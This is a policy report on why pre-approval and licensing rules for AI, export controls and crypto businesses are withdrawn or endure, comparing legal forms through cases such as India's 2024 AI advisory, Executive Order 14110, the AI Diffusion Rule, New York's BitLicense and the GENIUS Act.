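# Why pre-approval rules for AI and other technologies get reversed, and what makes licensing last

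## What pre-approval rules are and how they end

A pre-approval rule, or licensing rule, forbids the release of a product until a public authority approves it. In the United States, a manufacturer with a new medicine or aircraft design must test it and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for approval. Over the past three decades, governments have applied similar rules to encryption software, commercial drones, cryptocurrency businesses and artificial intelligence. Some of those rules are still in force, while India's approval requirement for AI models lasted two weeks.

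Much of the current argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models available. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license developers of these models (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, 2023). In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing and, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, expressly excluded mandatory licensing. The same month, his Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's most advanced models.

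### One model under different rules

Under a notification rule, a company that wants to sell a newly trained frontier model tells an authority about the release, perhaps including test results, and goes ahead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI worked roughly this way, requiring developers to report certain test results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite the order as an example of testing without an approval requirement.

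Registration means entering a model in an official register. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares it to ticking a box, because officials learn which models exist and can react when something goes wrong, but do not judge whether a model is good enough to sell. A law may go further and require the company to test, for example, whether the model helps a novice build a biological weapon. If the law gives officials no power to block the sale, a bad result may embarrass the company, but it can still sell the model.

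In an outside audit, somebody independent checks the developer's claims. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two American proposals for such audits. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill of July 2026, would have auditors assess large developers every six months. A discussion draft from June would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, mainly responsible for licensing such auditors. In both proposals, the auditor holds the licence. Under liability, a company can release a model without meeting any requirement in advance, but a court may order it to pay if somebody suffers harm and sues.

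Under pre-approval, a company cannot release a model until the authority agrees. Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and they stress the combination. The regulator can insist on proper tests because the firm cannot sell without them. The applicant bears the burden of proof. Under the definition that *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) quotes, the activity is unlawful until the firm has shown otherwise.

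Official names are a poor guide to which rule a company faces. Guha and colleagues point out that American pesticide "registration" is really licensing, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it. Rules can also change from one kind to another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a requirement to give advance notice of a training run could become a compulsory risk assessment, and then a requirement to get permission to train. It also describes how regulators could come to use the test results that developers now share to authorise or refuse deployment.

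A voluntary scheme can work like a pre-approval rule if companies are punished for refusing to take part. The June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to trusted partners. The libertarian Cato Institute calls this "a licensing system in disguise" because it expects retaliation against companies that decline. One clash with one company is weak evidence for that prediction, though OpenAI also held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request that month. A useful test of whether a scheme amounts to pre-approval is whether an official refusal can keep the product off the market.

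### Why approve before release

The advantage of punishing harm afterwards is that nobody has to examine all the products that never hurt anyone. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four factors that should decide between this approach and regulating in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what the system costs to run.

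A hypothetical example illustrates the middle two. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the company is worth $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying at any price below that. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected bill is $10 million, or $5 million if victims could trace the damage to it only half the time. A company that thinks only about lawsuits would therefore spend at most $5 million on the precaution, a twentieth of the expected harm. The argument is weaker for the richest developers, who could pay for a great deal of damage, and strongest for small firms or harms larger than any firm's assets.

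Some harm also cannot be undone. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped a liquid antibacterial medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, the liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before sale. The FDA could at least send inspectors to collect the bottles, but an AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy has the model. Because the weights could be stolen before release, *Certified Safe* would start approval before training. A rule that applies only at release would also give no protection against dangerous use inside the company.

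Pre-approval rules also produce evidence that nobody would otherwise produce. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Carpenter and Ezell explain that firms test more because a regulator usually wants more proof than they would want for themselves, and that a firm with another product on the way has reason to behave well over the current one.

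Pre-approval depends on tests that measure the danger. Drug reviewers have a molecule they can identify, trials they can observe, and long experience of what tends to go wrong, such as liver damage. Frontier AI has some advantages too. Few companies can afford to train it, which *Certified Safe* counts in favour of licensing. But a crash test works by imitating a crash, and Guha and colleagues ask what a regulator should imitate when a model has no single use. *AI Model Registries* (2024) concludes that licensing suits mature industries and that a register should come first. The quality of the tests probably matters most, because a regulator with poor tests is guessing and its veto makes those guesses binding.

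### What approval costs

Companies' most common objection is delay. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro compares AI model development cycles, which last months, with the five to nine years the FAA takes to approve a new aircraft. Aircraft are an extreme comparison, since FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a drug application, but even that is a long time in a market where a rival may appear next month. Review is also seldom the main expense because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, most of the cost comes from the experiments before it.

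The effect of a pre-approval rule depends heavily on its default, which is whether a product counts as approved or stays blocked if the authority misses its deadline. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to refuse, and Congress raised that to 180 in 1962. A short deadline with approval as the default protects applicants from a slow office, but it also lets through products that nobody had time to review.

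Regulators sometimes approve dangerous products and sometimes block useful ones. An official who approves a dangerous product will have to answer for it at a public hearing, but when an official blocks a useful one, the complaints come mainly from its maker, because the people it would have helped may never learn that it existed. This gives officials a constant incentive to ask for more testing.

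Licensing can also protect existing firms, which can afford the paperwork, from competition. In their 2023 brief, Guha and colleagues observe that several companies calling for AI licences might gain from them, and cite estimates that occupational licensing can raise prices and reduce employment without necessarily improving quality.

Despite these costs, pre-approval is not necessarily worse than relying on lawsuits. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* finds that regulators make mistakes because they lack information, that liability fails because some firms escape suit or cannot pay, and that using both regulation and liability is generally better than relying on either alone.

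### How rules end or weaken

A pre-approval rule ends most simply when the authority that wrote it withdraws it. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) describes how India's technology ministry told platforms on 1 March 2024 to seek permission before deploying "under-tested" AI models, then revoked the demand on 15 March. The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter to require Anthropic to get an export licence. Such a letter imposes the requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that use of the letter unprecedented. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department lifted the requirement 18 days later in return for commitments on security and reporting, but kept the option of reimposing it.

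A new government may also repeal a rule it inherits. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required export licences for advanced chips and some model weights, in its last week. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In May 2026, the law firm Pillsbury was still advising clients that the rule remained legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it only that November, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document created new chip licences, so the repeal did not end chip licensing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the new licences.

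Courts can strike a rule down, or a government may change it first because it fears losing in court. The second happened with American encryption controls, which the government loosened after an appeals panel ruled against them in 1999 but before the litigation was over. A legislature may postpone a rule's start, as California's did with its crypto licences. The approval requirement may also remain while exemptions spread until few products need approval. A rule is "softened" if it stays in force with a narrower scope, easier conditions, wider exemptions or a later start.

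Three pressures recur behind these endings: industry opposition, foreign availability, and a shortage of reviewers. Foreign availability, the supply of an equivalent product from places the rule does not reach, strengthens industry's case against the rule. Castro makes this argument about AI models that foreign developers publish for anyone to download. Reviewers are scarce because few specialists join government; Guha and colleagues put the share of new AI PhDs who do at less than 1 percent in 2023. The workload depends on the threshold, the measurable line, such as training compute or key length, above which a product needs a licence. If the threshold is low, a small office receives more applications than it can review.

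The remaining pressure is legal challenge. Opponents may argue that no statute gave the agency the power to issue the rule, or that the rule is a prior restraint. A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it happens, and US courts allow it only under strict conditions. Repeals can run into legal problems too. GAO, Congress's auditor, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

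### The cases

"Legal form" in the table means the kind of act that creates the duty: an advisory, a letter, an executive order, an agency regulation or a statute.

| Rule | Legal form | Start | Time in force | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US approval of new drugs | Statute | 1938 | Since 1938 | Congress strengthened it in 1962 |
| US review of medical devices, including those with AI | Statute | 1976 | Since 1976 | Still in force |
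| US encryption export licences | Executive order and agency regulation | 1996, in their Commerce Department form | About three years at full width | Commerce softened them in 2000 |
| US case-by-case approval of commercial drones | Exemptions under a statute | 2014 | About two years | The FAA replaced most approvals with a general rule in 2016 |
| New York crypto licence | Agency regulation | 2015 | Since 2015 | Still in force |
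| US bank regulator's consent to banks' crypto business | Letter | November 2021 | Just over three years | New leadership rescinded it in March 2025 |
| China's checks on public generative AI services | Agency regulation | August 2023 | Since August 2023 | Still in force |
| India's permission for AI models | Advisory | 1 March 2024 | Two weeks | The ministry revoked it |
| EU licence for crypto service providers | Statute | December 2024 | Since December 2024 | Still in force |
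| US AI Diffusion Rule | Agency regulation | 15 January 2025 | 22 months on the books, never enforced | A new administration repealed it |
| California crypto licence | Statute | July 2025, later July 2026 | None before July 2026 | The legislature postponed it by a year |
| US licence requirement on Anthropic's models | "Is informed" letter | 12 June 2026 | 18 days | Commerce lifted it after the company made commitments |

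Twelve cases alone cannot establish that statutes last and letters do not, though the second column suggests this and it may be right. The sample includes only cases that people wrote about, which favours dramatic reversals and famous agencies over licensing schemes that never got out of committee or ran quietly for decades. The possible causes of a reversal also occur together. India's advisory angered start-ups, had no clear basis in law and left its key terms undefined, all within a fortnight, and comparing it with other cases cannot show which of these ended it. Legal form also depends partly on politics. A government that can pass a statute already has broad support, and that support may be what keeps the rule in force. The newest rules have not yet ended, so their time in force is only a minimum.

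This report therefore calls a rule "durable" if it still requires approval before release after a change of government, a serious court challenge, or both. Calling a rule durable does not mean it is good. It may have lasted for decades because the companies it shields from competition support it. Similarly, a rule reversed within two weeks may have deserved to be, if it never defined what it covered. Carpenter and Ezell decline to say whether approval regulation is the best arrangement even for medicines, where the United States has had it since 1938.

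## Choosing the legal form: three AI rules that governments withdrew

Anyone who wants a pre-approval rule has to choose the kind of legal act that will create it. Speed is one reason to choose an advisory, which a ministry can publish within days, over a statute, which a legislature may argue over for years. But a government may also find it easy to withdraw a rule that was easy to make.

| Legal form | Who creates it | How fast | Who can undo it, and how |
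|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A ministry or agency | Days | The same office, by publishing another notice |
| Letter to one company | An agency, using a power it already has | Days | The same agency, by sending another letter |
| Executive order | The President | As long as the drafting takes | Any later president, by signing another order |
| Agency regulation | An agency, using a power the legislature gave it | Often a year or more, sometimes weeks | The agency, by issuing another regulation, or Congress, by a resolution of disapproval |
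| Statute | The legislature | Usually years | The legislature, by passing another statute |

The table describes American practice, except for the advisory, which is from India. Courts can also strike down any of the binding forms. A letter or an executive order can bind a company only if a statute already gives the government the power to do so.

Regulations vary most in how quickly they can be adopted. An American agency must normally publish a draft, take public comments and explain its final decision, and it must follow the same steps to repeal the rule. It must also send each new rule to Congress, which has 60 days to disapprove it under special procedures, according to GAO. Congress exempted export controls from the comment stage, so the Commerce Department can put an export regulation into force first and read comments later.

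### India's permission requirement

In February 2024, a few months before India's general election, a journalist asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether the policies of Narendra Modi, the prime minister, were "fascist". Gemini's answer caused outrage, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it broke the rules for online platforms and the criminal law. His ministry published its advisory on 1 March.

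Gemini may not fully explain the advisory. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a note by an Indian law firm, cites press reports that the advisory grew out of the ministry's existing work on a new digital law. But the Internet Governance Project points to Krutrim, a recently launched Indian chatbot that gave users many fabricated answers without causing a similar controversy. It therefore seems unlikely that unreliable chatbots in general were the ministry's main concern.

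The permission requirement covered "intermediaries" and "platforms" that offered Indian users "under-tested" or "unreliable" models. The advisory did not specify how much testing was enough, so a company could not tell whether it had to apply. It also set out no application procedure, deadline for the ministry's answer or grounds for refusal. Companies still had to report within 15 days on what they had done to comply.

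The legal basis was weak too. The ministry relied on India's Information Technology Rules of 2021, under which intermediaries such as search engines, web hosts and social networks must take certain precautions to keep their protection from liability for what users post. Because companies risk losing that protection, the ministry has some leverage even when its advice has no legal force. But the rules' definition of an intermediary did not mention AI models, and the Internet Governance Project thought a court challenge was possible. On 4 March Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, said that the advisory, including its approval requirement, was not binding.

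Start-ups had not read it that way. According to Nachiappan, they warned that the requirement could put young companies out of business before they had a working product, and would favour larger firms that could afford the compliance work. Other critics spoke of a new "license-raj", after the permit system that governed much of Indian industry until 1991. Chandrasekhar replied on social media that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and that start-ups would not need permission. Vaishnaw said that it covered only "significant social media intermediaries", a category that depends on the number of users. The ministry wrote neither exemption into the text, and the two do not match, because a start-up can have millions of users and a large AI developer may not run a social network.

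On 15 March it issued a replacement, which dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report but kept most of the other duties. Platforms were still expected to prevent unlawful content, bias and threats to the electoral process, label unreliable models, warn users about the consequences of breaking the rules, and mark synthetic media so that others could trace it. AZB & Partners found the replacement broader than the original in one respect, because it asked platforms to make sure AI use complied with every law in force, not just the rules on content. The firm considered it non-binding as well.

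India has since moved further from licensing. The ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommended relying mainly on existing law, without a separate AI statute for now. In February 2026 the ministry amended the 2021 rules to make the labelling of synthetic media compulsory, so labelling moved from a non-binding advisory to a binding regulation within two years. Neither the guidelines nor the amendment revived the permission requirement.

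### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most capable general-purpose models. The companies had to disclose current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected them from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for a model that learned mainly from biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

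The rule required only notification, so officials could not block a release. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for legal authority, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. It had lasted just under 15 months. The order covered far more than reporting. Its eight guiding principles included supporting workers and advancing civil rights, and the 2024 Republican platform promised repeal partly because of what it called "Radical Leftwing ideas" in the order. The reporting duty can hardly explain the repeal, since it fell on a handful of rich companies and consisted of paperwork about tests they mostly ran anyway. A narrow order about large training runs might have attracted less hostility, though nobody can check this.

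In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed writing the duty into a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it did not finish the regulation before the change of government. Trump could not have repealed a finished regulation with his signature alone.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before Biden left office. Exporters already needed licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The new rule extended the requirement to the whole world, then relaxed it according to destination. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. Most countries fell in between, and buyers there faced national quotas unless they qualified for special treatment.

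The rule also created the first general American licence requirement for exporting AI model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, but exempted those whose developers had publicly released the weights. Foreigners did not need a licence to use an American model through a website, because they did not receive its weights.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed the rule as soon as it came out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The rule also split the European Union's single market by including ten member states among the eighteen favoured allies and leaving out the other seventeen. The European Commission objected publicly on the day the Biden administration announced it. The rule was already in force, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and the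 public comment period ended the same day.

Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes Commerce calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising something much simpler. GAO noticed that the web page version of Commerce's announcement described the repeal as "announced" while the PDF described it as "initiated". "Initiated" was accurate, because the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

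Legal procedure does not explain most of that delay. Commerce had sent a repeal notice to the White House for review on 7 May 2025, before the announcement, according to *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025), on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. The same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that Commerce submitted a draft replacement on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. Commerce could act quickly by formal means when it wanted to. In autumn 2025 it issued a rule extending export restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies, then suspended it by regulation about six weeks later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). More likely, officials could not decide what should replace the Diffusion Rule and felt little pressure to hurry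 once companies had stopped worrying about it.

Some companies still had reason to worry. GAO found that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, and a rule cannot take effect until the agency sends it to Congress, so the announcement's legal effect was doubtful. Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring an export case, so a later administration could in principle pursue shipments made while this one was not enforcing the rule. The firm also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which can apply to companies that deal in goods they know somebody exported illegally.

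The announcement also cast doubt on an older licence requirement that the administration wanted to keep. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips were going to a third country. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so when Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, exporters reasonably asked whether the requirement still applied. Commerce replied on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that it was still fully in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

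The formal repeal finally took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed the worldwide licence requirement and, as Morrison Foerster point out, the export classification for model weights, so no general licence requirement for weights remained. It kept a few pieces of the Diffusion Rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing. The new chip licences that came with the repeal cover two situations:

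- Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold works out at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files reports.

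This is narrower than a worldwide licence requirement, but it is not obviously the much simpler rule that Commerce had promised. In one respect it goes further than the Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Commerce had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, and the new requirement narrows that position.

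### How much the legal form explains

Biden's order and the Diffusion Rule are useful to compare because the same administration issued both and the same successor disliked both. The new president revoked the order on his first day, while the regulation formally remained in place for 22 months, so the legal form affected how long the text lasted. It made much less difference to what companies had to do. Although repealing a regulation properly takes some work, a press release was enough to stop enforcement, and no exporter ever had to apply for a licence under the Diffusion Rule.

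Both American withdrawals followed a change of government, but that cannot explain India's, where the same ministers issued the permission requirement and withdrew it. Nor does it explain why the Trump administration kept and built on the November 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters, which came from the same agency as the Diffusion Rule and took the same legal form. When Trump took office, the 2023 requirement had been in force for more than a year, and it was aimed at China, which both parties wanted to restrict. The Diffusion Rule was days old and also restricted friendly countries. The administration later relaxed some chip controls on China, but it kept the requirement to apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case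 review for certain applications.

So whether a government wants to end a rule probably depends more on the rule's content and who objects to it than on its legal form. Legal form then affects how quickly the government can end it. The 2009 position on cloud computing fits this account. It began as an advisory opinion, one of the easiest legal acts for Commerce to issue, yet it lasted 17 years. It spared companies a burden, so the firms best placed to lobby against it had good reason to leave it alone. An advisory that required those same firms to get permission would face their opposition from the start.

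However, a rule's legal form can also affect its content. A comment stage slows a regulation down, but it also gives people a chance to question unclear terms before the government commits itself. India's ministry skipped that stage, so it was asked what "under-tested" meant in public, after it had committed itself. Commerce took comments on the Diffusion Rule only after issuing it, so allied governments were objecting to a finished text. Fast legal forms may fail partly because they let officials publish rules that are not ready. If so, governments should consult even when the law does not require it.

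A statute would have protected these rules better, because no president or minister can repeal one alone, but it would not have guaranteed enforcement. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Days later President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that order several times while he looked for a buyer. Even so, Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores for more than three weeks, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. The law allowed fines of up to $5,000 per user, and the next administration might not honour a promise not to collect them.

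## Testing the legal form: crypto approvals under letters, regulation and statute

Cryptocurrency is a better test of how much legal form matters than India's advisory, Biden's order and the Diffusion Rule, which covered different things and angered different people. Since 2015, American authorities have required approval for crypto business by regulation, by letter and by statute. The technology was the same each time, and so were many of the companies with a stake in the outcome.

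### Letters to banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve share supervision of state-chartered banks. In 2020 and early 2021, the OCC published three letters telling national banks that they could hold customers' cryptocurrency and the cash reserves behind stablecoins, and use stablecoins for payments. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

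In November 2021, under a new president, OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1179* (2021) began requiring banks to notify their supervisors in writing before starting any of these activities, then wait for a written "non-objection". A bank had to show that it could control the risks, from hacking to money laundering, and that it understood the applicable laws. Banks already engaged in the activities could continue. The letter set no deadline for the supervisors' answer. The OCC justified the requirement with an old doctrine, under which an activity is not part of the business of banking if the bank cannot carry it out safely. The agency could therefore present a new approval requirement as a clarification of existing law, without asking for public comment.

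Banks made 21 requests for the OCC's consent, according to Ledger Insights' *OCC allows banks to hold crypto for gas*. The OCC granted nine and decided that four did not need its consent, and banks withdrew the other eight. All nine approvals were for permissioned blockchains, which are shared databases that only approved participants can join. Ledger Insights believes that all nine went to Citi and JP Morgan. The OCC approved no stablecoin or cryptocurrency projects, although it never formally refused one.

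The FDIC's version was vaguer. In April 2022, it asked banks to report any crypto plans and promised feedback "in a timely manner" (FDIC, 2022). Two months later, the heads of its supervision divisions told staff in *Procedures for Reviewing Notifications of Engagement in Crypto-Related Activities* (Eberley and Pearce, 2022) that notification was "not a requirement". But the same procedures required the Washington office to review almost all feedback before a bank received it. The standard request to a bank that wanted to offer crypto trading listed 26 items, including board minutes, staff training materials and recordings of what customers would see on screen.

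Meanwhile, the FDIC was writing to individual banks to ask them to pause. The FDIC inspector general's *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023) found that the agency had set no timetable for reviewing the banks' replies and had not defined what would end a review. One bank asked for approval, but the FDIC had no procedure for giving it. The agency replied that its April letter "does not provide for the issuance of an FDIC non-objection", and that the bank should not proceed until it had feedback.

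By January 2023, the FDIC knew of 96 banks that were interested in crypto or already involved. It later disclosed 25 pause letters to 24 institutions. Travis Hill, who became acting chairman in January 2025, said that most of the banks that asked "simply stopped trying". Hill had criticised the policy before then, so his account is not neutral. But the inspector general had reported the lack of deadlines in 2023, while the officials who made the policy were still in charge. Those officials accepted the criticism and added time limits in February 2024, almost two years after the first pause letters.

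The FDIC called this notification, but in practice it was pre-approval, because a bank that received a pause letter could not realistically go ahead. Banks tend to do what their supervisor asks because the same supervisor examines them, rates them and rules on their mergers. That probably explains why Coinbase, a crypto exchange, rather than a bank, backed the lawsuit to obtain the pause letters. Grewal (2025), Coinbase's chief legal officer, complained to a House committee that the FDIC had told banks to stop however small the activity was.

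The Federal Reserve asked for advance notice in August 2022. A year later it added a non-objection process for stablecoins, according to Winston & Strawn's *Federal Reserve Withdraws Crypto-Asset Guidance* (2025).

Supervisors had reasons to worry. The value of all crypto assets fell from $3 trillion in November 2021, the month of the OCC's letter, to $1.2 trillion in April 2023. Two banks with many crypto customers, Silvergate and Signature, collapsed in March 2023. Still, Mayer Brown (2025) points out that supervisors rarely make a bank prove its controls before it starts a permitted activity. They normally check those controls during examinations, once the business is running.

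All three agencies dropped their requirements within seven weeks in spring 2025. The OCC rescinded its letter on 7 March, according to the OCC's *Summary of Interpretive Letter 1179 Requests*. The FDIC (2025) followed on 28 March, and the Federal Reserve Board (2025) withdrew both of its letters on 24 April. Banks no longer had to ask first, but they still had to run any crypto business safely and lawfully, as Banking Dive reported.

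New leaders explain the first two withdrawals but not the third, because Jerome Powell chaired the Federal Reserve both when it issued its letters and when it withdrew them. Long, Naib and Behar (2025), in *FRB Rescinds Previous Guidance Regarding Crypto Activities in the Banking Sector*, link the Fed's decision to a 1 April letter from the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee. If they are right, pressure from Congress was enough to end an approval requirement without a change in the agency's leadership.

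The letters also made the process hard to defend. Because it had run entirely through private correspondence, opponents could describe it as a secret ban, and the lack of any approved stablecoin projects seemed to support them. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC releases correspondence on crypto activities* (2025) reports that the OCC's new leaders accused their predecessors of misusing their authority to "debank" lawful businesses, or cut them off from banking. The OCC then put the old requests and its replies online.

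### New York's BitLicense

New York's Department of Financial Services took longer over its rule. It published a draft in July 2014, received more than 3,700 comments, published a second draft in early 2015 and adopted the final regulation that June. Any company that stores, transmits, exchanges or issues virtual currency for New Yorkers needs a licence, known as the BitLicense. Shops that only accept bitcoin and people who only write software do not need one. A company can instead apply for a state trust charter, which brings wider powers and closer supervision.

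Applicants pay a $5,000 fee, which the department keeps if it refuses them. Bitstamp, a European exchange, said it spent about $100,000 on its application, including lawyers and staff time. Applicants submit fingerprints and background reports for their senior people, along with financial statements and a business plan. They must also have a compliance officer, programmes against money laundering and hacking, and as much capital as the department requires. A licensee needs further approval before launching a materially new product.

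The regulation gives the department 90 days to decide on a complete application, but the department judges when an application is complete and can extend the period. It received 22 applications in the first round, in summer 2015. Circle, a payments company, got the first licence that September. A subsidiary of Ripple got the second in June 2016, and Coinbase and the Japanese exchange bitFlyer got theirs in 2017. In those two and a half years, the department granted four licences, plus trust charters to two other companies. It granted at least five more licences in 2018, and by the middle of 2020 about two dozen companies held a licence or a charter.

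The exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and ShapeShift stopped serving New Yorkers in summer 2015 instead of applying. Delays mattered less to companies that were already in business and applied on time, because they could keep operating until the department reached a decision. Bittrex, another exchange, did so for more than three years. The department refused its application in April 2019, after finding accounts in names such as "Elvis Presley" and "Donald Duck". Bittrex disputed the findings. In this case, the delay let a company that the department eventually judged unfit keep operating, while a newcomer with better controls would have had to wait for approval before it could start.

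Theo Chino, who had set up a business helping New York corner shops take bitcoin, challenged the regulation in a state court in 2015. The department regulates financial products and services, and Chino argued that bitcoin was neither and that the department had therefore made law that only the legislature could make. A judge dismissed the case in December 2017 because Chino lacked standing, meaning he had not shown that the regulation itself had injured him. The dismissal left open whether the department had the authority to issue the regulation. Chino's argument has been harder to make since 2022, when the legislature let the department charge licensed crypto companies for the cost of supervising them, which suggests that legislators accepted its right to license them.

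The department also made the licence easier to get. In June 2020, it proposed giving newcomers a conditional licence if they worked with a company that it had already approved. The original regulation had allowed conditional licences, but the department had rarely used them. PayPal received the first one under the new approach in October 2020, with Paxos, a chartered trust company, as its partner. PayPal received a full licence in 2022. The department also let licensees add new coins under a policy it had approved in advance, without seeking its consent for each one. Even after these changes, a company still needed the department's approval before it could open for business.

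New York had never licensed the exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. But a licence did not guarantee that a firm would comply with the rules. Genesis Global Trading, licensed in 2018, agreed in January 2024 to give up its licence and pay $8 million after the department found failures in its compliance programmes.

The BitLicense remains in force in December 2026, after more than eleven years, but it only weakly meets this report's definition of a durable rule. Its one well-known court challenge failed before the judge reached the main argument. New York has changed governors since 2015, but both were Democrats, so no opponent of the rule has had the power to repeal it.

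### The GENIUS Act

President Trump signed the Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act, or GENIUS Act, on 18 July 2025, twelve weeks after the Federal Reserve became the last of the three agencies to stop asking banks to get consent for stablecoin business. The law requires anyone issuing a payment stablecoin in the United States to get approval first, with criminal penalties for those who don't. It passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of coins. States can license issuers with up to $10 billion of coins outstanding if their rules are similar enough to the federal ones.

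Under the OCC's proposed rules, applicants have much more protection than banks had under the letters. Pillsbury explains that the agency has 30 days to tell an applicant whether its file is substantially complete, then 120 days to decide. If it misses the second deadline, the application counts as approved. A rejected applicant is entitled to a hearing. Davis Polk notes that the OCC modelled the process on the one it already uses for new national banks, so its staff have experience with a similar process.

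The Act also bars regulators from refusing an application because the coin would run on an open, public network. The three bank agencies had raised that objection in January 2023, when they called issuing crypto assets on such networks "highly likely to be inconsistent with safe and sound banking practices".

An agency can still delay, because the 120 days begin only when it accepts that the application is substantially complete. It could keep asking for documents, as the FDIC did, but it would have to explain what was missing. Under the OCC's procedure, it must also eventually return an incomplete application, so the applicant at least learns the application's status.

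Implementing the Act has taken longer than Congress planned. Regulators were supposed to finish their rules by July 2026. The OCC proposed its rules in March and was still seeking comments on the application forms in late July (Orrick, *OCC seeks input on payment stablecoin licensing and registration applications*, 2026). It issued the final version on 21 October, leaving the requirements on money laundering and sanctions to a later rule (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

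According to Cahill, the FDIC aligned its proposal with the OCC's, and the Treasury will use the OCC framework as the baseline for judging state regimes, which would include New York's. The Federal Reserve was further behind, and banks' comments on its proposal were still in the news at the start of December. PYMNTS's *Banks Ask the Fed to Let Them Share a Stablecoin Issuer* (2026) describes requests for closer coordination between agencies and reports that some bankers suggested making issuers show they comply with consumer protection law before they get approval.

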